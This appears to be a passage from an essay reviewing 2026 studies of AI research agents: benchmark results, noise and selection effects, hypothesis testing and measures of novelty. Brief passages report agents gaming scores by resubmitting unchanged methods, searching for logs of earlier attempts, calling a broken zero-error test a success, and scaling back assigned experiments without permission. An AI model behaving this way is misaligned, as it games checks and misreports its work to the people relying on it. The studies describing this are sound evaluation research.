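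Some agents exploited the noise on purpose. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. A check for cheating on TasteVal found none in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Nobody invented anything

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model with web access compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. It sorted them into four classes:

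- "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings.
- "Composed" submissions combine published parts in a new way but leave each part essentially as it was.
- "Modified" submissions change the structure of at least one published part.
- "Invented" submissions contain at least one structural part that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 submissions was invented, and the same is true of about 1,600 individual experiments from the most successful runs, including experiments that failed. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most from better runs were composed. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol, making up at most one in 30 for any earlier model.

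None of the experts' submissions were labeled as invented either. 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, and with only 24 experts, that 8% is about two submissions. So the labels are not evidence that people were more original than the models on these tasks. With 40 GPU hours and a score to maximize, combining known methods may have been the best strategy for both. The labels also depend on one language model's search of the literature, and the model could have missed an obscure source for an idea or failed to recognize a new one.

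### When the problem and the score are not supplied

TasteVal compares a model's average run with the best of about three experts, which makes it harder for the models. The models also spent about a thirtieth as much money as the experts, and might have done better with more.

Other features of the contest probably favor the models. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. Every experiment fits on one GPU, while leading AI companies work at a far larger scale and run many experiments in parallel. The Researcher also gets a problem that somebody else has chosen, along with a good measure of progress.

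Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and the validation data on four tasks to test how much the measure of progress matters. The models knew only that a score existed, and nearly always built their own tests. On those tasks, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.

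TasteVal does not test the choice of problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer, with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had said which proposal in each pair they preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. But the test measures agreement with researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better.

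Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent without giving it a score to improve. They took the research questions from two teams' unpublished papers and gave each one to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model access, and computing time for experiments, and it had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The original researchers reviewed and rejected both papers, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol led to similar failures.

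The agents did all the programming without help, but they managed their budgets badly. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, even though their own automated reviewers had never recommended acceptance. The comparison was uneven because the human teams had worked on their questions for months. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, Kirgis and colleagues describe both rejections as unambiguous. Opus 4.8 nearly matched the best experts on TasteVal, where somebody else had supplied the problem and the score.

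## Checking whether an agent tests hypotheses

An agent can be very good at improving a score without finding out why any of its changes worked. Suppose an agent in Karpathy's loop replaces one part of the model with a simpler part, and the score improves from 0.990 to 0.985 bits per byte. The simpler part might help the model learn more from each piece of text. Or it might only run faster, so that the model gets through more text in its five minutes of training. Either explanation would account for the better score, and the loop keeps the change either way.

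The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the change elsewhere. If the new part is only faster, its advantage may disappear on a different GPU. To find out, a researcher could train both versions on the same amount of text, however long each takes. The agent has no reason to run this comparison in the loop, because doing so would not improve the score.

### Five checks

A reader who has an agent's logs can look for five things:

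1. Before the run, the agent wrote down what it expected, precisely enough for the result to prove it wrong, as Popper required.
2. The agent changed one thing at a time, or later removed the parts of a combined change one by one.
3. The agent repeated identical runs to measure the noise, as the strongest experts in TasteVal did, and ignored smaller differences.
4. The agent ran at least one experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results.
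5. The agent, or somebody else, tested the final claim on held-out data.

An engineer who only wants a better program needs the repeated runs and the held-out data, but one who also wants to claim why it is better needs the other three checks too. Changing one thing at a time is only a rule of thumb, because two changes may help only in combination. Statisticians have designs that vary several things at once and still separate their effects.

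An agent can score well on questions about data by analyzing the data or by answering without it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents 18 questions about single-cell data, which records how active each gene is in individual cells. Agents running on Claude answered 95% correctly with the data. Without it, they still answered 83% correctly, from memory or by ruling out the other options.

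Zhang and Li then edited the data files so that the evidence either disappeared or pointed to a different answer. Agents answered the original question correctly and also responded to both edits in only 41% of cases. One agent noticed that the gene it needed, PECAM1, was missing from the file but still gave it as the answer. Sticking to the original answer may sometimes be reasonable, since a biologist whose data contradicted a textbook might suspect a mislabeled file. But the agents' prior knowledge clearly made them less likely to follow the data. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names on ten tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%.

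### The best of many useless changes

As with the scaffolds that Gideoni and colleagues tested, noise misleads more as an agent tries more things. Suppose that an agent tries n changes, none of which has any effect, and that the scores vary around the same average in a bell curve. On average, the best score lies this many standard deviations above the mean:

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single result falls below x. For the best result to be x, one of the n results must equal x and the other n − 1 must fall below it.

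| Useless changes tried | Average best result, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

The figure for 100 also follows from *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, which gives the average distance between the highest and lowest of 100 results as 5.015 standard deviations. On average, the best result is half that distance above the mean.

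If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.001 bits per byte, the best of 100 useless changes will look about 0.0025 better than it is. A single run would score that well by chance only about once in 160 runs, so the result looks convincing to anyone who sees only the winner. Running the winner again is a simple remedy, because the second score was not selected as the best of many.

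A keep-or-discard loop can make these errors permanent. Suppose the loop scores the starting version once, tries 700 useless changes, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. The first change has a 1/2 chance of setting a record, the second 1/3, and so on, so the loop keeps an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 changes, or about six. Karpathy's two-day run of about 700 experiments found about 20 improvements. Luck could explain several of them but is unlikely to explain them all.

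*AutoLR* (2026), a paper on automating experiments with recommender systems, calls this mechanism the "KEEP ratchet" because each false gain becomes the baseline for later trials. The loop may then reject real improvements, since they have to beat a lucky score.

### Research as fuzz testing

Repeating the winning experiment helps show whether a gain is real, but it doesn't help an agent decide what to try next. He and colleagues argue that most automated research systems use one score for both purposes. They think these systems should work more like fuzz testing, which keeps the two purposes separate.

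Few of the altered inputs a fuzzer tries cause a crash, so crashes alone provide little information to guide its search. Many fuzzers therefore also record coverage, meaning which branches of the program's code have run. When an altered input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer saves that input and alters it further.

Credit for partial progress saves trials here, as it did with the 20 switches. Suppose a program crashes only on inputs that begin with four particular characters, and it checks them one at a time. Each correct character makes the program run a new branch. With 256 possible characters, a systematic fuzzer that records which branches have run needs at most 1,024 trials, compared with up to 4.3 billion without that record.

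High coverage doesn't prove that the program has a bug, so that requires a separate test, such as checking for a crash or running a tool that detects illegal memory access. He and colleagues want a similar arrangement for research agents. After each experiment, an easily computed signal, such as whether the result ruled out an explanation, would guide the agent. The final verdict would come from a replication or a hidden test that the agent could not use during the search. The two should be separate because an agent that pursues a signal may learn to inflate it.

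He et al. do not settle what the guiding signal should be. Even in software testing, the fuzzer with the highest coverage does not always find the most bugs.

### Three kinds of particle

They tried the idea on *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a set of 22 simulated worlds in which particles obey invented laws. The agent places test particles, observes their noisy paths, then submits a law as computer code with a written explanation. The benchmark tests the law on new particles, and a language model grades the explanation from 0 to 1 using an expert's marking guide.

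After replaying 31 archived runs, He and colleagues found two patterns of failure. In the first, the submitted law did not fit the agent's own data. One such law missed the observations by 3.7 standard deviations of the noise. In the second, the law fitted everything the agent had seen but was wrong. One agent had tested only mild conditions, in which the right and wrong laws make the same predictions. Its law also predicted the held-out paths to within the noise, so a test on held-out data can miss a wrong law if the data doesn't include conditions where the rival laws' predictions differ.

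He and colleagues then gave an agent two extra readings after each experiment. "Surprise" is the gap between the current law's predictions and the data, measured in units of noise. The "envelope" is the range of conditions the agent has tried. The agent had to comment on both before it could continue. When the same readings appeared at the top of the prompt instead, the agent went through a whole run without mentioning them.

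One of the worlds contains three hidden species of particle. Without the readings, the agent tried twelve laws, and its error on its own data stayed above 20 times the noise level. Its final law predicted the test paths well enough to pass, but its explanation scored 0.4, below the 0.75 that He and colleagues required. With the readings, the agent got stuck at the same point. In the fourth round it noted that the error was far above the noise, and decided to test whether the species carried different charges "rather than collect more redundant trajectories". The error then fell to about twice the noise level, and the explanation scored 1.0.

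He and colleagues present this as a single worked example, not an evaluation. Luck could explain the difference, because runs by the same agent vary widely. In Wiemann and colleagues' own tests, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on one attempt, but 50% when it had five attempts and needed only one success. A proper test would repeat both versions many times in many worlds.

He and colleagues accept that Bayesian experimental design, an established way to choose informative experiments, is the better choice where researchers can supply an explicit probability model, a defined set of possible experiments, and a measure of how useful each result would be. They recommend their own cruder signals where researchers can't. This is their reply to critics who may say that their approach is just Bayesian experimental design.

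Their reply about novelty search is less convincing. Novelty search rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, whatever their scores. He and his colleagues say novelty search needs a person to define which differences count, whereas a fuzzer reads coverage directly from the running program. That is true of software, but in the physics example people chose both readings. The envelope, for instance, depends on which experimental settings somebody decided to track.

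### Expected information gain

Bayesian design puts a number on how well an experiment separates rival explanations. If each explanation has probability p, the uncertainty about which one is right is its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result:

H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

Two equally likely explanations have an entropy of 1 bit. In the example of the simpler part, another five-minute run would have an expected gain of zero, because both explanations predict the same score. Now suppose the researcher trains both versions on the same amount of text. The advantage has a 90% chance of surviving if the part learns better, and a 10% chance if it is only faster. Either result leaves one explanation with a probability of 90%, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53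 bits. (These bits measure uncertainty removed, not guidance.)

*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, a system that uses this calculation to design psychology experiments. Each theory is a program that predicts people's choices. Auto-Psych picks the questions that best distinguish between the current theories, recruits paid participants online, and collects their answers. One agent then looks for patterns that the best theory doesn't predict, and other agents propose new theories.

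In one task, people judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. Auto-Psych ran nine experiments with 359 people, in three separate series. Each series produced a theory that fitted people's answers better than the four published theories it started with.

In a second, stricter test, people had to guess which object a speaker meant by a word such as "glasses". Three series again produced three new theories. Prystawski and colleagues then publicly registered their planned analysis and tested the theories on data from 1,108 people. Two of the three did better than the best starting theory, but the third did not, and without this step it might have passed for a discovery too.

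The winning theory for this task had 17 adjustable numbers, while the starting theories had at most seven. Prystawski and colleagues removed its mechanisms one at a time, and the first five removals made almost no difference to its predictions. One of those five mechanisms dealt with black-and-white pictures, which the experiments never used. Further removals made the predictions worse, so some of the complexity was necessary.

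Auto-Psych also came close to recovering hidden theories that its makers had used to generate artificial answers. It succeeded even with deliberately odd ones, such as the theory that sequences with more heads look more random, so it wasn't just repeating the literature. But expected information gain can only separate theories already on the list. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge the simulation by Dubova and colleagues in which random experiments did better, and chose half of the questions for the final test at random.

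### Worlds with altered laws

Strange laws are useful for testing agents because an agent can't recall them. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), built five worlds with such laws for *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, and each has about five hidden rules. An agent called Albert had up to 24 hours to find the rules with simulated instruments.

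Albert found all five chemistry rules with GPT-5.5 and every causal relationship with Gemini 3.5 Flash. It found no more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics with either model. These agents can therefore discover some rules that contradict what they learned in training.

The scores overstate the agents' ability, however. Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three runs in each world, and the best of three noisy results is about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. They also did not penalize false rules, so an agent that found three rules and invented two more scored the same as one that found three and stopped, although a scientist would trust the second agent more. In early trials, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts, so ARIA had to isolate each run.

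In a second ARIA test, agents had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material. The measurements were noisy, but the final score depended on the material's true quality, so a lucky reading did not raise it. Letting the agents write their own analysis code or remember strategies from earlier runs helped surprisingly little.

Wiemann and colleagues tested the choice of experiments more directly, by replacing the agents' choices with random ones. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with experiments they chose themselves, while the open models did about equally well either way. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of any model, but its explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments while its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settled on a law early and then only adjusted the numbers in it.

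### What agents do unprompted

AI agents often don't test their ideas when nothing requires them to. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. The agent ignored evidence it had gathered in 68% of the records and made a claim it never tested in 53%. It revised its view in response to contrary evidence in only 26%.

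These runs used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which are now well behind the best models. A language model did the labeling. The percentages would be easier to interpret alongside the same analysis of human laboratory notebooks.

Agents can also misjudge their own results. One team set agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code to take four research ideas from conception to publication, and three of the attempts failed. The agents described an error of exactly zero, which usually means a test is broken, as successful validation. When a difficult method ran out of time, they replaced it with an easier one instead of fixing the problem. In the fourth attempt, the original idea also failed, but the agents investigated why, and a conference accepted the resulting paper.

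*Into the Unknown* (2026) reports similar habits in newer agents, including one running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents accepted weak checks of their own work and scaled back the assigned experiments without permission.

Developers can require some of the missing steps. In *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), a successor to The AI Scientist, one agent must write a falsifiable hypothesis before another runs the experiment. Later steps remove single changes from the winning program, and the final evaluation can use held-out data. But repeated runs are optional, and the system still replaces its best program whenever a working candidate scores higher.

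### People fail the same checks

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a secret rule. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. Many people suspect a rule such as "even numbers rising by two" and try 8-10-12. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so triples like that always fit and never expose the mistake.

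*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that only six people named the right rule at the first attempt, though 21 eventually did. Those six had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their own hypothesis for every one that fitted it, while the others had proposed 0.24. Psychologists call the tendency to look for supporting evidence confirmation bias.

Testing examples that fit one's guess is not always a mistake, however, as Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) explain in *FALSIFYBENCH*, following earlier work by Klayman and Ha. If someone guesses that the rule is "any increasing numbers" when it is actually "even numbers rising by two", trying 1-2-3 gets a no and refutes the guess. The habit works badly in Wason's game because the rule there is broader than most people's first guess.

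Language models have the same weakness in similar games. The 11 models that Jhaveri and colleagues tested found between 6% and 73% of the rules. Prompts based on techniques that help people, such as thinking of an opposite example, raised the average from 42% to 56% for models that reason before answering. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' version, which uses categories of words, the best of 12 models succeeded 75% of the time, and models that more often tried to refute their guesses did better. All these models are old, and the rules differ from Wason's, so the success rates don't show whether people or models are better at this.

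*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that scientists need years of training to learn to ask what would prove them wrong. That training doesn't remove the temptation to report only the best result. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measures how much a researcher gains by training a model with several random seeds and reporting only the best result. Picking the best of 10 seeds raises AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by 0.016 on average, and picking the best of 100 raises it by 0.026. The second gain is 1.6 times the first, as the bell-curve calculation predicts for pure noise. The gain nearly disappears in datasets with 5,000 or more examples.

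Many published scientific results don't hold up. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported trying to repeat 100 published experiments. The original experiments found a statistically significant effect 97% of the time, and the repeats 36%. Some repeats may have failed because they were too small or differed from the originals, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all the failures.

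The psychologists could discover this because the original papers described the experiments well enough for others to repeat them. Research agents' experiments could be easier to repeat, since a computer can record every step, but developers often don't publish the records. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result for only 38%. Without the run records, a reader can't tell whether a reported success was the first attempt or the best of many.

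## Checking whether the ideas and the questions are new

A result can replicate every time and still be nothing new to specialists. On TasteVal, for example, Jaffe and Sherburn found that neither the models nor the experts had invented anything in their submissions.

People use "novelty" to mean at least three things. One is a new combination of known parts, as when Li's agents connected three existing backbones. Another is a new concept or representation that lets a field think about its subject in a new way, such as Max Planck's idea that matter exchanges energy in fixed units. A third is a new question about something nobody was studying, as when Kepler asked what rule links the planets' distances to their periods. An agent may produce many new combinations without ever asking a new question.

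### How researchers measure novelty

To compare thousands of ideas, researchers usually rely on text embeddings. A neural network turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine distance between ideas a and b is

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. This works best for new combinations, and even there an old idea in unusual words can look new, while a radical idea in the field's ordinary vocabulary can look old.

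Different measures of novelty can also disagree about the same run. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes a system that built a network of linked concepts. After a few hundred rounds, the number of distinct concepts was still growing, but the system's distance from its starting point was not.

To tell whether a concept is new, someone has to search the literature for earlier versions, and they can easily mistake a new name for a new concept. A new question is even harder to judge, because comparing it with earlier papers can't show whether it is worth asking, and expert opinion helps only if the experts agree.

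Ratings of ideas that haven't been carried out can mislead too. In an early test, judges rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas, but less feasible. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* notes that the advantage disappeared once experts carried out the ideas, and that reviewers then preferred the finished projects based on researchers' ideas. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

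### How varied the models' hypotheses are

The largest set of expert ratings comes from Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a language model to extract each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses. 26 models were given the puzzle and background, but not the hypotheses, and proposed as many hypotheses as the paper had. The preprints' authors rated five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

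Nineteen of the models answer without reasoning first, and their hypotheses for a given paper tended to resemble one another. The hypotheses of the seven reasoning models were as varied as those of the human authors.

All 26 models rarely proposed a null hypothesis, which predicts that an effect is absent. Authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, but every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, no model did. Web search and fuller background didn't close the gap. Bao and colleagues suspect the training data, because scientists seldom publish null findings. Training a model to please users doesn't seem to be the main cause, since models without that training didn't consistently propose more null hypotheses.

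The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because authors write their papers after seeing at least some results. An author who found no effect can claim to have predicted that, while a model has to predict the result without seeing it. Still, predicting no effect where a field expects one is an easy way to be original, and the models rarely did so.

Bao and colleagues also used the ratings to check automatic measures of novelty. When a scientist had rated two hypotheses differently, scores based on unusual word sequences, embedding distance and several other measures were higher for the more novel one only about as often as chance. Language models did no better when they scored ideas one at a time, and they favored ideas from models. On a nine-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' hypotheses 6.67 for novelty and the authors' own 4.36. The scientists' ratings also have a weakness,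 because the scientists knew that an AI had written what they were rating.

### What happens when agents choose the direction

The models in that study were all given a puzzle to solve. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) instead asked agents for a complete research idea, including the question, and gave them only the titles and abstracts of five related papers. They tested GPT-5.4 and four open models with 8 to 35 billion weights. Each model worked in four agent frameworks, including The AI Scientist, and also with a single plain prompt. Together they produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas.

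| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine distance between two ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Cosine distance from the average of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The human papers are the starting papers in the first row and later papers that cite at least one starting paper in the other two. Tang and Yang took the most frequent 10% of keywords in the field's papers from the following year and counted how many appeared anywhere in the pooled ideas.

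The agents' ideas were more alike than human papers in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. Part of the gap probably comes from the task, because an idea based on five abstracts at once will tend to lie between them, while a human paper may cite one of the five for a minor technique and be about something else.

Keyword coverage doesn't really measure novelty. An idea scores well if it matches what many people went on to study, so an original idea that nobody else had would score nothing. The smallest and oldest model, Llama 3.1 8B, came closest to the human papers, with 36.3% against 39.1%, while GPT-5.4 reached only about half the human figure. Given this ranking, keyword coverage probably doesn't measure research ability either.

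Tang and Yang also estimated each idea's likely impact from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. The agents' ideas scored lower, but this is weak evidence because the citations of similar papers barely predict a paper's own citations (rank correlation 0.155).

### Few new concepts from 936 agents

Embeddings can't count new concepts, so somebody has to read the papers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics. The agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work.

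The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 main studies on it with 166 papers that leading conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a fault in a test setup that the agents had built themselves.

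However, this compares human papers that conferences had accepted with unfiltered studies from the agents. Suppose the conferences accept one submission in four. In the extreme case where no rejected paper contained anything new, only about 23% of all human submissions would have introduced something new, close to the agents' 20%. The real figure must be higher than 23%, but it is certainly lower than the 90% found among accepted papers.

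In a second comparison, which avoided the conference filter, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 human preprints from the same months, with authorship hidden. The human papers scored only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale, and the aggent studies scored 2.01 points higher for rigor. If the Gemini models have the bias that Bao and colleagues found, the true gap in novelty is wider.

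The agents were willing to report negative results. The laboratories came to give these results the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis held up. But in 68% of 552 abstracts with null results, the agents mistook the lack of a significant effect for proof that there was no effect.

### Zahavy's argument about the jump

A new benchmark is a modest kind of new concept. The largest kind is a new set of axioms, the starting assumptions of a theory. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump to new axioms, using general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as the example.

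When Einstein began working on general relativity in 1907, Newton's theory had almost no errors to learn from. Experiments had shown, to about one part in a billion, that a body's resistance to a push matches the pull of gravity on it. Astronomers blamed the one known anomaly, a drift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would therefore have kept Newton's theory. Deduction couldn't have produced the new theory's axioms either, because it starts from axioms. Einstein imagined someone falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and drew from this the equivalence principle, that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy thinks this step depended on a bodily sense of falling, which a model can't get from text, but that a model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory from Einstein's principles.

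The point about errors fits a program that learns from astronomical data, but a language model learns from what people write about physics, including their complaints. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein was bothered by a clash between theories, since Newton's gravity acts at a distance while electromagnetism works through fields. That clash was an error to fix in 1907, though it was not in the data. Zahavy thinks an AI could find it much as it finds a bug in a program.

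The assumption about text is also open to doubt. The facts in the thought experiment, including that light and heavy bodies fall alike, had been in print for centuries. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) argues that some discoveries need no body, because they consist of recognizing that two separately developed structures are the same. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) suggests that the equivalence principle may be one of these. It also cites a reply to Zahavy, which points out that Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from quantum theory. However, Feynman already knew which equations he had to reach.

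Balani and Panda's own example is better. In 1900 Planck explained the spectrum of hot bodies by assuming that energy comes in units proportional to frequency, an idea that no bodily sensation suggests. They go too far in saying that Planck had no data to work from. He first found a formula that fitted new measurements, then used a counting method borrowed from Ludwig Boltzmann to find assumptions that would yield it. One of the great advances in physics therefore relied on fairly ordinary steps, fitting a curve and borrowing a method, that a language model can also do.

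Because Zahavy says "incapable", one clear success would refute the claim. The clearest would be a model that has read nothing written after 1906 and proposes the equivalence principle, which Einstein had in 1907. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on old text, but its cutoff is too late for this test. The paper checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events, since a model that knows about events after its cutoff must have seen later text. Failure by an earlier model wouldn't prove much, because there is far less old text to learn from. Success would count only if the model also narrowed down its proposals. If it listed 10,000 principles and one was right, whoever picked that one out would have done most of the work.

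Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested whether a model can take a smaller step, dropping its usual answer when that answer breaks a rule. In the simplest puzzle, the model has to fill in a hidden set that links two other sets. The usual answer is a set with one element. Shi and colleagues then add the rule that a certain operation must swap some of the hidden elements, and the only set that meets all the conditions has three. In one family of such puzzles, three of the 14 models gave the usual answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra rule, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with it.

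These models can evidently abandon a default, but somebody gave them the rule that excluded it, whereas Einstein had to find his own. The agents that Rowstron and Chadha put in worlds with altered laws found some unfamiliar rules, but their experiments gave them plenty of data, and Zahavy doesn't object to induction when data is plentiful. AI proofs of open problems in mathematics don't settle the question either, because the argument about bodies concerns the physical sciences.

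Most scientists would also fail Zahavy's test, since few ever take part in one of Kuhn's revolutions. Failing it would therefore distinguish models from Einstein, but not from the average physicist. Even Einstein's jump involved years of trial and error. By 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had found almost the right equations but rejected them because of a mistake, and it took two more years to get back to them.

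### Choosing the question

Ordinary scientists do have to choose questions, so the evidence against agents is more relevant here. Tang and Yang had a language model compare each idea with its five starting papers. By this comparison, 90.4% of the ideas had a new method, but only 10.5% had a new question. A question counted as new if it was absent from those five papers, so some of these questions had probably appeared elsewhere. But much human research also applies new methods to old questions.

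*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared what researchers published in 2026 with more than 90,000 proposals that six models had based on the literature up to 2025. The models matched the researchers in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches. Like keyword coverage, this comparison measures agreement with the field and would penalize a good idea that nobody pursued.

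In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) judged questions and study designs separately. Their test, SnyderBench, is named after James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who once advised Hall. They showed 19 models summaries of 22 Snyder papers and asked each model for 15 proposals, each pairing an important causal question with a study that could answer it. This gave more than 260 usable proposals. PhD candidates and AI graders then compared a model's proposal with a condensed Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged which one's design would answer its question more convincingly and which one would teach more about American politics.

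GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's in 9% of comparisons. Nearly all the leading models released since January 2026 have won more often than they lost, mainly because they learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or history splits people or places into comparable groups. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 93% win rate on design. No OpenAI model won half its comparisons on the choice of question, and only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder there.

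The design result makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Snyder had to find real data and carry out each study, while a proposal only has to sound workable. Some of his papers are also decades old. The models may even have achieved their good designs by proposing weaker questions, because a clean natural experiment is often about something minor.

Hall and Myers point out a different problem with the result on questions, which is that their human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. They suggest that people may value a good political science question partly because a person asked it, in which case a model has no fixed standard to meet. But if every grader had chosen at random, all the models would have won about half the time. Scores well below half suggest some shared preference, at least among the AI graders.

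Experts disagree in this way outside political science too. For their test on AI safety proposals, Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their differences, then kept only the pairs that the researchers felt strongly about. Models may well be poor at choosing questions, but a test can't measure this precisely while experts disagree this much.

### Models, prompts or selection

Some of the narrowness comes from how people run the models. In Tang and Yang's data, ideas from the plain prompt were the closest to the starting papers, at a distance of 0.265. Ideas from Agent Laboratory, a framework of agents with instructions to propose something "unlike anything seen before", reached 0.382, closing about four-fifths of the gap to human papers. Yet these ideas covered fewer of the next year's keywords and were slightly more alike than those from the plain prompt. Instructions can evidently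 move a model's ideas further from the starting papers without making them more varied.

Maier reports that in controlled trials in the 936-agent study, agents that saw one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Anthropic's nine agents also settled on similar ideas until people gave them different starting points.

Other evidence suggests that the models themselves narrow the range of ideas. Ideas from two different models in the same research area were still closer together (0.570 on average) than two human papers, so running several models doesn't fully solve the problem. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range of the five, although Bao and colleagues found reasoning models as varied as people. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Bao and colleagues supplied the question. Models seem able to give varied answers to a given question but drift toward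 the same few questions when they have to choose their own.

People then narrow the range further by choosing what to pursue. In the ratings Bao and colleagues collected, scientists' willingness to pursue an idea depended about two and a half times as much on its probability of being true as on its novelty. The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. If an agent proposed a strange but good idea, its human supervisor might well pass it over.

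Published papers are therefore an awkward comparison. They come from the projects that weren't dropped, and thousands of people with different training wrote them, whereas five models wrote all the ideas in Tang and Yang's study. A fairer test would give individual researchers the same five abstracts, ask each for 20 ideas, and have a judge who didn't know the source compare the best idea from each list. One person's 20 ideas would probably also look alike.

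## Mathematics and laboratory science, where checking is cheap or costly

An idea doesn't count as a discovery until somebody has checked it, and the time and effort this takes vary greatly between fields. A computer can check a long proof overnight, while a biologist may need years to test one claim about bacteria.

The cost of each trial determines how well guided a search has to be. Suppose a laboratory has $10,000 to spend on trials and hopes for one success. At 10 cents a trial it can afford 100,000 trials, so a success rate of one in 100,000 is enough. At $1,000 a trial it can afford only ten, so it needs a success rate of one in ten. That rate is 10,000 times higher, which means the second search needs about 13 more bits of guidance than the first.

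### Ten thousand agents on one problem

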